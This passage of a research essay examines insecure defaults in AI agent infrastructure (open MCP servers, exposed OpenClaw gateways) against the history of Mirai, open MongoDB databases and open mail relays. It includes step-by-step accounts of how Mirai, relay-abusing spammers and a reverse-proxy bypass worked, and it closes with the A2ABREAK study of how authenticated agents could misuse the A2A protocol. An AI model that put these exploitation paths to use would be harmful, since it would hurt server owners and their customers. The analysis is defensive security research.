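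NIST's project begins with agents inside companies, where an employer controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the first phase and say that later phases could cover public-facing agents. The Lisbon hotel can therefore find detailed official advice on managing its own booking agent, but NIST has not yet worked out how the hotel should treat a stranger's agent.

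## Do operators keep the default they are given?

Operators mostly keep a default if their software works with it, and change it if it gets in their way. An open default therefore tends to last, because a server without a login works for its owner. A closed default lasts when it takes the owner almost no effort, as with a password that the software generates itself, but many owners will switch it off if it blocks something they want to do. Cameras, databases, MCP servers and the AI assistant OpenClaw all roughly fit this pattern, although nobody seems to have tested it in a controlled experiment.

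### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. It got in mainly by trying factory passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed how it spread in a 2017 paper, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until it found one that accepted Telnet, an old protocol for logging in remotely.
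2. It tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, picked at random from a built-in list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, it sent the address and the password to a server that the attackers ran.
4. A separate program logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device joined the search.

Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of that autumn. The number briefly reached 600,000 in late November, but by then a new variant was also exploiting a flaw in home routers, so factory passwords alone don't explain the peak. On 21 October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, cut many people off from Twitter, Netflix and Reddit.

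The owners had little reason to act, since an infected camera still worked as a camera. Some could not have changed the Telnet password anyway, because the manufacturer had written it into the device's software and the settings page had no option for it.

An earlier study gives a better idea of how long people keep a factory password. In 2010, Cui and Stolfo reported more than 540,000 devices that anyone on the internet could log in to with the factory password, over 13% of the embedded devices they found. They followed about 102,000 of these, and four months later more than 96% of those they could reach still accepted the factory password. The 13% is harder to interpret, because the researchers could only try passwords they knew.

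### Databases left open

Early versions of MongoDB, a widely used database, accepted connections from any address and didn't ask for a login. In December 2016, attackers began emptying open MongoDB databases and leaving ransom notes, often asking for 0.2 bitcoin. By 10 January 2017, researchers had counted more than 27,000 affected databases. Many victims who paid got nothing back, because the attackers had deleted the data without keeping a copy.

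MongoDB's developers had changed one of these defaults more than two years earlier. From version 2.6, released in April 2014, the standard Linux packages accepted connections only from the same machine. The developers extended this to every package in late 2017, after the attacks, but left the login optional.

John Matherly, who founded Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015. Upgrades had not solved the problem by December, when he counted at least 35,000, many of them running version 3.0, which came with a safer default setting. Matherly suggested that operators had changed the setting, or that they had upgraded but kept their old configuration files. In the second case, operators kept a default that the developers had abandoned.

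Operators had reason to change the setting because a website often runs on a different machine from its database, and a database that only accepts local connections can't serve that website. Once an operator had opened the database to the network, the software still didn't require a login. Operators would probably have kept a login requirement if it had been the default, but MongoDB's developers had only restricted network access, the default that operators were most likely to change.

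The problem continued for years and affected other databases too. Ferrari and colleagues scanned several cloud providers between October 2019 and March 2020 and found 12,276 misconfigured databases of various makes.

### Laws against shared passwords

California's law on connected devices took effect on 1 January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the manufacturer can satisfy the law by giving each device its own password or by making the user set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

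The UK has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024. The ban also covers passwords based on a simple counter, such as "camera0001" and "camera0002". A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Since 1 August 2025, the EU has applied security requirements to radio equipment, which includes almost anything with Wi-Fi. The European Commission accepted a technical standard as proof that a device meets them, but manufacturers can't rely on the standard alone if the device lets the user go without a password, for example through a "skip" button during setup. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require most digital products, including software, to have a secure configuration by default. A company that sells agent software in the EU may therefore have to ship it closed. Open-source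 projects with no commercial activity fall outside the law.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these laws. Isolating it would be difficult because the laws cover new products while old cameras stay in use for years, and a manufacturer that changes a model for California may sell the same model everywhere. A unique password fairly clearly stops an attack that relies on a list of 62 known ones, but how much this reduced the total number of infected devices is unknown.

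### Four counts of open MCP servers

Like early MongoDB, MCP is open by default. If a developer puts a server on the internet and does nothing else, anyone can call it. Four groups have looked for such servers, and their results seem to conflict.

The most informative study is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for traces of MCP and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered like MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 servers by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

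Censys, which scans the whole internet, started looking for MCP on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that four days later it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000, though most of that increase probably came from the new scan reaching more of the internet. Censys asked each service what it offered but never used any of the tools. About 90 services had tools with names like "run_command" and "shell_exec", which suggest that a caller can run commands on the machine. Another 61 searched for or booked flights, hotels and transport.

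In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the security company Wiz reports that it found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments it examined (the servers and services that an organisation runs with a cloud provider). About one in six of those with MCP had at least one MCP server that could be reached from the internet. About 70% of the reachable servers listed their tools to an anonymous caller. About 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One server disclosed a named person's retirement balance without requiring a login.

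The oldest count is now mostly of historical interest. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 servers through Shodan in 2025. The company checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone. (Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers, but this is a coincidence.)

| Study | Where the servers came from | What the researchers did | Servers open to anonymous callers |
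|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines | Opened a connection and checked for a login | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Censys | Its own scan of the internet | Listed tools, called none | All 12,520, since the scan could only list servers that allowed it |
| Wiz | Organisations' cloud environments | Listed tools and called some of them | About 70% listed tools, about 42% returned data |
| Goldberg | Shodan | Listed tools on a sample | All 119 in the sample |

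### Why the figures differ

The Censys and Knostic figures don't show what share of all MCP servers are open, because their methods could find almost nothing but open servers. Censys acknowledges that its scanner could not have listed the tools of a server that used MCP's optional authorization properly. Knostic searched for servers that answered a greeting without a login, so its 100% figure was largely a result of the method.

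The figure from Zhou and colleagues includes servers with logins in its denominator, but it may still be too high. They kept only servers that gave a valid MCP answer to the opening message, which might have excluded servers that reject unknown clients with a plain error. The search engines can also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which larger companies often use.

The scans also counted different things as open. A hotel's server might show everyone that it has a booking tool but demand a login when somebody tries to use it. Censys would count this server as open, and Wiz would include it in the 70% but not the 42%. Wiz avoided calling tools that create, change or delete records, so some servers outside the 42% may still accept harmful calls from strangers.

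Many open servers contain nothing worth protecting. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, meant for a company's internal use, mistakenly gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" that seemed to offer API keys on 18 machines, and concluded that it was probably a trap for attackers or a fabricated test.

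Some service names in the Censys data suggest that developers published sample code with few changes. The most common name, used by 362 services, was LangGraph, which is a framework for building agents. Another 69 services were named "weather", like the example server in MCP's tutorial. A developer who hasn't changed the name probably hasn't thought much about authentication either, though a demonstration may not need it.

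Other operators leave their servers open on purpose. Wiz points out that many MCP servers allow anonymous access by design, which makes sense for a server that offers public timetables or product documentation. Because this choice matches the default, these servers look the same in a scan as those whose operators never considered the setting.

Counting servers can also overstate the number of separate decisions behind them. In the Censys data, 42.6% of services had exactly the same tools as at least one other service. One group of 319 belonged to the "Civic Agent Network", which had a separate server for each local area. If one developer left out the login and then made 319 copies, the scan would count 319 open servers. Zhou and colleagues removed such duplicates only from the servers they tested in detail, where 387 of 1,118 were redundant.

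### What a login leaves unprotected

An operator who adds OAuth has moved away from MCP's main default, but the OAuth software has its own defaults. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The sample was far from random. The researchers chose servers that advertised automatic registration of new clients, because they could test those without registering by hand. They then had to exclude 316 servers that restricted access through strict company controls, and those servers were probably among the better protected.

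The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, came from automatic registration. An attacker could register a client that sends authorization codes to the attacker's own web address, then persuade a user to click a link and approve the request. The attacker could then exchange the code for access to the user's account.

This flaw is not entirely the operators' fault. An operator who wants to admit unknown clients can't know their addresses in advance, and MCP's maintainers had recommended this kind of registration. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers often choose it because it is convenient and comes ready-made in OAuth software. If that is right, the 114 servers mostly show developers keeping a default.

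Two other results are harder to excuse. On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken the secret that stops a thief from using a stolen authorization code. On 72, the approval page didn't show where the code would go. OAuth is often poorly implemented outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, attackers could get around the protection against stolen codes on 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% for MCP, on a less representative sample.

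### Two scans, two protocol versions

Censys reported that 89.4% of the services it found used the March 2025 version of MCP. Wiz reported that nearly all the servers it studied still used the first version, from November 2024, and gave this as a reason they had no authentication. If Wiz is right, much of the problem should disappear as operators upgrade.

The results probably differ because the scanners proposed different versions. Under the rules for these versions, Model Context Protocol requires a client to propose a version when it connects. The server must answer with that version if it supports it, and with a different one if it doesn't. A server that supports all four versions that existed in April 2026 would therefore report the November 2024 version to a scanner that proposed it, and the March 2025 version to a scanner that proposed that one.

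Neither company says which version its scanner proposed. Censys' article describes March 2025 as the current version, although MCP had released two more by then, so Censys' scanner probably proposed March 2025. Wiz's result is what one would expect from a scanner that proposed November 2024.

The Censys figures also count against Wiz's explanation. A server that supported only the first version would have reported that version to Censys, and only 8.3% did. The two companies looked at different servers, perhaps at different times, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 8.3% and "nearly all". Most of the servers probably supported a version with authorization rules, but their operators hadn't turned authorization on. The Censys data can't show how many servers supported the newer versions, since one that did would still have answered "March 2025".

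Some software didn't follow the version negotiation rule. One server kit answered every client with its latest protocol version until *fix(server): Implement MCP protocol negotiation* corrected this. A scanner can check how old a server is by proposing the newest version and recording which version the server returns.

Scanners will also have to change. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol has no opening exchange, and clients instead state the protocol version in every request. A scanner that sends only the old opening message could miss a server that supports only the new version. Counts made with the old method could therefore fall even as the number of servers grows.

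### OpenClaw was closed by default and still exposed

OpenClaw is a test of the opposite case because its main control program, the gateway, had a closed network setting by default. Whoever controls the gateway controls the assistant, which may have access to its owner's email, calendar and files.

News coverage has confused what the defaults were. Bitdefender stated that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces out of the box. OpenClaw's documentation and code show otherwise for ordinary installations, although the statement is true of containers, the self-contained packages in which people often run software on servers. The developers also changed several other defaults in January 2026:

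| Version | What happened by default |
|---|---|
| Before 2026.1.8 | An assistant with no allowlist could answer messages from anyone. |
| 2026.1.8 | Unknown senders had to pair with the assistant first. |
| Before 2026.1.29 | The gateway accepted connections only from its own machine. These needed no login unless the owner had set one, but the setup program generated a token automatically. |
| 2026.1.29 | The gateway required a login for all connections, including local ones. |
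| Current version | The same applies on ordinary computers. In a container, the gateway listens on all interfaces, but it refuses to start that way without a login. |

OpenClaw's release notes, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), describe the first change. Owners could still open their assistants to everyone, but only by changing the policy and adding an asterisk to the allowlist. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records the login rule. The code change behind that rule, OpenClaw's *fix*, shows that even before 29 January, the gateway refused connections from other machines unless the owner had set up authentication. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the current defaults.

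Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of OpenClaw gateways it could see rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 by 31 January, in the same week as the January login change. The security company SecurityScorecard later found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. So thousands of people had made OpenClaw reachable from the internet, even though it came with a local-only setting.

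Most of these operators had probably installed OpenClaw on a rented server. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, an analysis of 17,470 gateways, found 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting networks. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, so an assistant on a laptop stays hidden even if its owner changes the setting. A rented server often has a public address. Its owner also needs a way to reach the gateway from home, and the local-only setting blocks the most obvious one, a direct connection. OpenClaw's documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel, which takes more effort to set up.

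OpenClaw's developers were also encouraging this use. The release that made the login compulsory added installation guides for DigitalOcean, Google Cloud, Oracle Cloud and Render, and a one-click installation on Northflank. In May, OpenClaw (2026) extended the container setting to Fly Machines, another hosting service. The documentation describes the container setting as a deliberate exception. A container that accepts connections only from inside itself would be useless to most people. Even with this setting, the operator or the hosting service normally has to connect the container to the internet.

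About half of the 17,470 gateways answered on the standard ports for websites instead of OpenClaw's own port. This suggests that their owners used a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors from the web and passes their requests on. With early versions, an owner could expose the assistant this way without changing any of OpenClaw's settings:

1. The owner installs OpenClaw on a rented server, skips the setup program and leaves the gateway on local-only.
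2. The owner installs a reverse proxy on the same server.
3. A stranger visits the server's web address, and the proxy passes the request to the gateway.
4. The gateway sees a connection from its own machine and accepts it without a login.

The developers tightened the handling of such connections shortly before they made the login compulsory. A related flaw remained in one of OpenClaw's connections to messaging services. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), that connection trusted any request that seemed to come from the same machine, even if the owner had set a password. The developers have since fixed the flaw. The local-only default was sensible on a laptop, but it assumed that requests that seem to come from the same machine really do, which is not true behind a proxy.

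However, most of the OpenClaw gateways Censys could see still asked for a token. Many owners had opened their gateways to the network but kept the login that the setup program had created. "Exposed" here meant that a stranger could reach the login page, so the OpenClaw figures are not comparable with Censys' count of MCP services, all of which answered without a login.

A scan can't detect assistants that stayed local, so the total number of installations is unknown. Without that total, the count of exposed gateways isn't enough to tell whether most owners kept the local-only default. If 200,000 people had installed OpenClaw by the end of January, about one in nine had exposed it, compared with about one in 46 if a million had installed it.

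### What operators change and what they leave

MongoDB and OpenClaw had much the same local-only network default, and many operators of both changed it because they wanted to use the software from another machine. A MongoDB database opened this way had no login unless somebody added one, while OpenClaw would not listen beyond the local machine without one. OpenClaw's login requirement is probably more valuable than the local-only default, because it still protects operators who have a good reason to change that default.

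An automatic login can still be insecure. OpenClaw's change log for 30 January lists a fix for a bug that could turn the default token into the word "undefined". Every affected gateway would have had the same easily guessed password, much like the cameras that Mirai infected. The gateway now rejects that word, blank passwords and the example passwords from its documentation. The last check helps because operators often copy sample settings.

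For MCP, the default explains only part of the exposure. Zhou and colleagues found that 59% of servers had a login, though the protocol didn't require one. Wiz found that five out of six cloud environments with MCP had no server reachable from the internet. Most operators in both groups had avoided the worst outcome, either through their own decisions or because a hosting platform or company network had a safer default. The other 41% of servers in the first study are a mixture of demonstrations, deliberately public servers and neglected ones, and no study separates them. A compulsory login would mainly help operators who neglected their servers, such as the company that left its customer records open.

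That company might not have noticed by itself. Wiz explains that an MCP server often connects to a database with one stored password for every caller. The database therefore accepts a stranger's request as it would an employee's, and nobody gets an alert about failed logins. Publicity can partly make up for the missing alerts. CyberDesserts (2026) reported that the number of exposed OpenClaw gateways fell sharply after a peak in February, and linked the fall to public scrutiny and repeated warnings. Censys still found 63,070 exposed gateways on 31 March.

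MCP's software kits could copy OpenClaw's rule. A kit would start normally on a developer's own machine but refuse connections from the internet until the developer had either set up a login or written a setting such as "allow anonymous callers". The operator of a public timetable would need to add one line. A scan still wouldn't show why a server was open, but the operator would have had to choose to open it.

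Operators are less likely to keep approval gates than logins, because a gate that stops an agent at every new hotel gets in the way, much as the local-only setting did. Many operators would probably turn the gate off, so its designers should plan for what will protect the agent without it.

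## Does closing the entry reduce abuse or move it?

An attacker blocked by a closed default can look for an open one elsewhere. Email has the longest record of what happens next. Between 1998 and 2002, operators closed almost all the mail servers that forwarded messages for strangers. Spam kept growing, and by 2004 it made up more than half of the email that one large filtering company handled. Closing the servers protected their operators, but most of the relief that ordinary users noticed came later, from filters at the receiving end.

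### Why mail servers forwarded for anyone

A mail server relays a message when it accepts the message from one outside computer and passes it on to another. A server that does this for any sender is an open relay. Open relays were normal and useful on early networks because many computers had no permanent connection. A message might cross several machines over telephone lines before it arrived, so operators forwarded mail for each other. Open relays later let travellers send mail through their usual server from wherever they dialled in.

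SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use, made relays easy to abuse. As the FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) explains, the sending server gives its own name, the sender's address, the recipient's address and then the message. Only the recipient's address has to be correct. A spammer could exploit this in four steps:

1. The spammer scans the internet for mail servers and tries to send a test message through each one. According to Word to the Wise's *Open relays* (2013), the subject line usually contains the server's numerical address, so every test message that arrives identifies an open relay.
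2. The spammer connects to one of these relays, gives a false sender and supplies one message with a long list of recipients.
3. The relay sends out the copies, using its owner's connection and disk space.
4. The recipients' servers see the relay's address instead of the spammer's, and the relay's owner gets the complaints.

Legal action was difficult too. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) gives the example of an American spammer who reaches American recipients through an innocent third party's relay in Sweden.

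### How relaying became closed by default

Most mail servers at the time ran Sendmail. In May 1998, Sendmail's *8.9.0 RELEASE NOTES* announced that the program would no longer relay mail for outsiders by default. Administrators could list domains that were allowed to relay, or restore the old behaviour with a setting called "promiscuous_relay".

The new default reached operators slowly. Nine months later, Rupp (1999) pointed out on a NetBSD mailing list that Sendmail 8.8.8 was "still open wide", and wanted the operating system's next release to include the newer version. Operators who used the version that came with their system had to wait for the system's developers to update it.

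Lindberg's document, published by the IETF as RFC 2505 in February 1999, said that mail servers MUST be *able* to refuse unauthorized relaying. It didn't require them to refuse by default. It suggested this rule:

- If the recipient belongs to one of the server's own domains, accept the message.
- If the sending computer is on the server's list of authorized computers, accept the message.
- Otherwise, refuse to relay it.

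The rule closed forwarding, but its first part still let any stranger write to the server's own users.

The second part caused trouble for travellers, because their computers had a different address in every hotel. Authenticated submission solved this by letting people log in to their mail server with a password from anywhere, which removed the best reason for leaving a relay open. John Myers drafted the method in 1995, and the IETF adopted it as a proposed standard in 1999. OpenClaw's compulsory login similarly lets users connect remotely, which its local-only setting does not.

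Blocklists gave operators a reason to close open relays. The network engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing the addresses of computers that sent spam, and this list became the main product of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), founded in 1996. A receiving server could check each connecting server against the list and refuse mail from those on it. Sendmail 8.9 included an optional setting for this. Another list, the Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS), covered servers that would relay mail for anyone, whether or not a spammer had found them. Its operator in New Zealand tested servers without permission, which many administrators considered abusive.

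An open relay worked well for its owner, as a camera with a factory password does. Once other servers used a blocklist, the relay owner's messages started to bounce.

### Open relays disappeared while spam grew

*Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports the best series of measurements. In each of five rounds, Hoffman picked 500 mail servers at random from the addresses on an industry association's mailing lists and tried to send a message through each one.

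The table compares the results with figures from Brightmail, a company that sold spam filters and said it processed about a tenth of all email. The 2001 figure comes from ClickZ's *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release*, the 2002 figure from InternetNews' *Spam Under the Tree*, and the last two from InternetNews (2004) and Silicon Republic's *Report claims global spam levels have stabilised*.

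| Date | Open relays in Hoffman's sample | Spam as a share of email, according to Brightmail |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% | – |
| July 1998 | 36.4% | – |
| July 1999 | 17.6% | – |
| January 2001 | 6.4% | 8% (all of 2001) |
| August 2002 | 0.4% | about 40% (all of 2002) |
| January 2004 | – | 60% |
| December 2004 | – | 67% |

Both series have weaknesses. On a mailing list of European network operators, Piet Beertema and others (1998) objected that 500 servers was a tiny sample and that the test missed many ordinary workstations that also relayed. People on an email association's lists may also have run their servers better than most. Still, *NZ Promiscuous Relay Survey (re-test)* shows a similar decline in a larger group. Of 3,791 servers in New Zealand, 32% relayed a test message in January and 20% in April.

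Brightmail had a commercial interest in high spam figures, and its customers may not have been typical. But Microsoft's *A visual history of spam (and virus) email*, based on one employee's archive, also shows spam rising sharply in 2002.

Sendmail's new default can't explain the whole decline in open relays. The share had already fallen by 15 percentage points by July 1998, when version 8.9 was only about two months old, so many administrators must have closed their relays by hand. No study seems to separate the effects of the default, the blocklists and the complaints.

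These figures show that abuse can increase hugely even when more than 99% of a popular entry point is closed. They don't support Hoffman's broader conclusion that the number of open relays had no bearing on how much spam people received, because spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open. A spammer also needs only a few relays, and if there were a million mail servers, 0.4% would still be 4,000.

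### Where the spam went

According to the FTC, many spammers switched to open proxies after operators began to close relays. A proxy is a machine that connects to the internet on behalf of an organisation's other computers. A badly configured proxy also passes on traffic from strangers, including connections to mail servers. The security company MessageLabs believed that more than two-thirds of spam in 2003 came through open proxies, though the FTC noted that the company didn't explain how it reached this figure.

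Spammers then began to infect home computers with viruses and send spam from them. Microsoft's anti-spam manager told the FTC in March 2004 that these machines sent between 15% and 60% of spam. This estimate may overlap with MessageLabs' figure, because an infected computer can work as a proxy. One internet provider found more than 600,000 open proxies or infected computers in 2003. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) write in *Agentic AI* that by the mid-2000s, large networks of infected machines had replaced open relays as the main way to send spam.

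Lindberg had expected something like this in 1999, writing that even if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the remaining 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server, though this would take more of their own resources. Spammers avoided most of that burden by using infected computers. It fell instead on home users, some of whom lost their internet connection when their provider noticed the spam.

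Spammers didn't entirely give up on open relays. Tony Finch reported 2,000 to 4,000 relay attempts a day in a mailing-list argument with Anderson (2005), who insisted that open relays "have nothing to do with spam". In 2013, Word to the Wise still saw fairly consistent abuse of open relays, but considered it less serious than abuse of compromised machines.

More recently, some spammers have rented residential proxies, services that send traffic through home internet connections. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined 104,299 spam emails sent this way. When receiving servers refused delivery, the reason was the content in 69.49% of cases, a blocklisted address in 30.19%, and failed authentication in only 0.31%. Spammers can quickly switch to another home connection when one is blocklisted, and innocent customers of the same internet provider may inherit the blocked connection's bad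 reputation.

### Checking the sender's domain

Closing relays did not stop spammers from lying about who they were. In 2004 the FTC advised Congress against a national "do not email" list, because spammers could use it to find valid addresses and nobody could identify them afterwards. It wanted a way to authenticate the sender's domain first. Three methods now do this:

- With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
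- With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes.
- With DMARC, introduced in 2012, the domain owner tells receivers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain in its "From" line. The owner can ask them to reject it, quarantine it or merely report it.

All of these began as voluntary measures, and their adoption has depended heavily on whether they are required. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that more than 95% of government domains use DMARC in countries that require it, such as the US and the UK, compared with about 12% in Chile, where it is voluntary.

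In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75%. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has also had to meet stricter rules, which require them to authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. That April, Google started to reject some messages that broke these rules, and Yahoo enforced an identical policy, as MediaPost reported. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that enforcement became stricter again in November 2025.

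Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. This measures sender compliance rather than the reduction in spam, because a spammer who sets up DKIM correctly also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages.

Google reported a more relevant figure in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). Users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen credits new security features, particularly AI models that examine messages, so the share of the improvement due to authentication is unknown.

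Many domain owners also do only the minimum. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports that the owners of 7.7% of the 1.8 million most popular email domains ask receivers to reject messages that fail DMARC. Other owners publish SPF lists so broad that they include strangers' servers at the same hosting company. emailexpert's *Unmasking Lazy Gatekeepers* reports that researchers warned the owners of more than 111,000 affected domains and saw 6,931 corrections within two weeks, so at most about 6% of the owners had acted.

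Attackers seem to have adapted again. Gamba and colleagues describe a shift from bulk spam to targeted phishing and to fraud that imitates business correspondence. Cloudflare's figures, as given in TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), fit this. Over a year, the share of scanned messages that passed DMARC rose from 87.5% to 89.3% and spam fell from 7.4% to 4.5%, but malicious messages rose from 5.4% to 10.7%. One company's data for two quarters can't show that any of these changes caused another.

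### What small mail servers lost

In the 1990s, anyone who could run a mail server could expect other servers to accept its mail. Today a small operator has to configure three kinds of authentication and build a reputation with a few large providers. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email services, 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 rules, though many of them probably sent too little mail for the bulk rules to apply.

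Large providers can reject messages even when the operators sending them do everything correctly. Hager and Petrlic (2026) studied rejected messages that complied with every policy and traced the errors to failures in DNS, the system in which domains publish their authentication records.

Early blocklists also made mistakes, sometimes listing whole regions or internet providers. But Gamba and colleagues point out that the lists' criteria were fairly public and that a listed operator could argue for removal. Large providers' filters now rely on private data, and senders usually don't learn why a message disappeared. The main industry forum on these questions restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. Gamba and colleagues don't claim that better filtering required this loss of openness, and they say their cases can't settle the question. Nobody seems to have counted how many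 small operators gave up.

### Abuse stopped, moved and made traceable

Closing a relay reliably stopped the abuse of that relay. Its owner no longer paid to deliver a stranger's spam or spent days answering complaints, so closing it was worthwhile even if the spammer moved to another server. Across the whole email system, filtering appears to have done more than closing relays to stop spam. Spam still reaches the large providers' servers, but much less of it reaches inboxes than in the mid-2000s.

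Most of the abuse moved from open mail relays to proxies, and then to infected computers. This shifted the harm from mail administrators, who could close a relay with one setting, to families who often didn't know their computers were infected.

Lindberg mainly hoped to make spam traceable. Without relays, spammers would have to use their own computers and domains, so receivers could block them and courts could take action against them. Infected computers largely defeated this, because tracing a message led to the home of the computer's owner instead of to the spammer. Authentication restored some traceability by linking a message to a domain. A spammer can still buy a new domain and authenticate mail from it, but receivers can treat unknown domains with suspicion and keep track of those that send spam.

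The money from spam was sometimes easier to trace than the messages. Gamba and colleagues cite research that followed spam from the message to the payment. The researchers found that thousands of machines sent the spam, but relatively few businesses handled the revenue. They considered those businesses the best place to intervene.

### What carries over to agents

Some MCP servers are much like open relays. If a server lets anonymous callers send email, fetch web pages or run commands, a stranger can use it to attack someone else from the owner's address. The roughly 90 services that Censys found with tools such as "run_command" may belong in this group. The email record strongly supports closing such servers by default, since this protects the owner and inconveniences legitimate strangers very little.

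The Lisbon hotel's booking agent is more like an inbox, because strangers contact it to deal with the hotel itself. Email inboxes have always accepted messages from strangers, and they still do after checks on the sender's domain and reputation and the message's content. Email's history therefore gives much less support for requiring the hotel to approve every travel agent before that agent can ask for a price.

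Filtering is harder for the hotel than for an email provider, though. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The recipient can usually delete a bad message that gets through, but a booking agent might already have reserved a room or revealed a guest's details by the time anyone looks. Mail filters can also hold a doubtful message for hours, while a travel agent expects an answer within seconds. This is another reason to leave price queries open and check bookings more strictly.

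Some designers have already borrowed from email. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an address at a domain. The sending domain signs every message, much as in DKIM, and the receiving domain checks the message and stores it until the agent reads it. The signature proves only which domain sent the message, and the receiving application decides separately whether to act on it. In tests with three domains, all ten runs ended in a hotel booking even though agents had gone offline or been replaced, and the extra servers added about 2.7 milliseconds. *L3M* (2026) is stricter about mail between agents in its own system. The host software fills in the sender's identity, so an agent can't supply a false one, and by default an agent can't write to others at its own level.

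Email blocklists would be harder to copy for agents. Anyone could prove that a mail server was an open relay by sending one message through it, but no single test shows that an agent will overstep its task. Blocklisting would also put less pressure on owners. A blocklisted mail server couldn't deliver its owner's mail, so the owner had to fix it. An open MCP server mostly answers calls, and its owner might not notice if careful clients stopped connecting.

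The makers of the most popular AI applications could penalize servers that let anonymous callers take risky actions by refusing to connect to them. Gmail's rules worked because bulk senders needed to reach its users, and a few AI companies may soon have similar influence. Their rules could also shut out competitors, so published criteria and a right of appeal would matter more than they did for the early blocklists.

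Neither relays nor authentication stopped spam from being very cheap to send. The FTC recognised this in 2004 but didn't propose a charge, because nobody had settled who should pay, how much, or to whom. *Agent-OSI* (2026) includes an option for the sending agent to pay a small fee to store its message until delivery. Such a fee could discourage a thousand copied agents from each sending the hotel a request, but if an attacker had taken over other people's agents, the owners of those agents would pay the fees.

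If operators closed anonymous access, attackers would have good reason to take over agents. Spammers who lost their relays switched to computers that other people trusted. An agent with a valid token is more useful to an attacker than an infected home computer was, because the hotel has already agreed to act on the agent's requests.

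## What happens when a misbehaving agent has valid credentials?

Authentication doesn't stop an agent with valid credentials from misbehaving. Under A2A, even when every agent authenticates and follows all of the protocol's rules, one customer's agent may be able to use another customer's conversation, and an agent can claim skills it doesn't have. Authentication is still worth requiring, mainly because it can help the injured party find out whose agent caused the harm and cut it off.

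### Eleven weaknesses that remain when everyone follows the rules

Security researchers often look for mistakes in running software, such as the OAuth flaws that Zhou and colleagues found. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, instead looked for gaps in the A2A specification itself. They assumed that every agent follows each MUST and SHOULD in version 1.0 and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. They then searched for harm that an authenticated agent could still do using only messages the protocol allows:

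1. A language model read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules of behaviour, and turned it into 929 formal statements. The team checked these against the original text.
2. Only 283 of the statements described how an exchange moves from one state to another, for example from "working" to "completed". The model combined them into a map of the whole protocol, which had 37 states and 76 transitions after the removal of duplicates.
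3. The model searched the map for missing checks. Five runs produced 17 possible weaknesses.
4. An automated review rejected one. Three members of the team then examined the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack.

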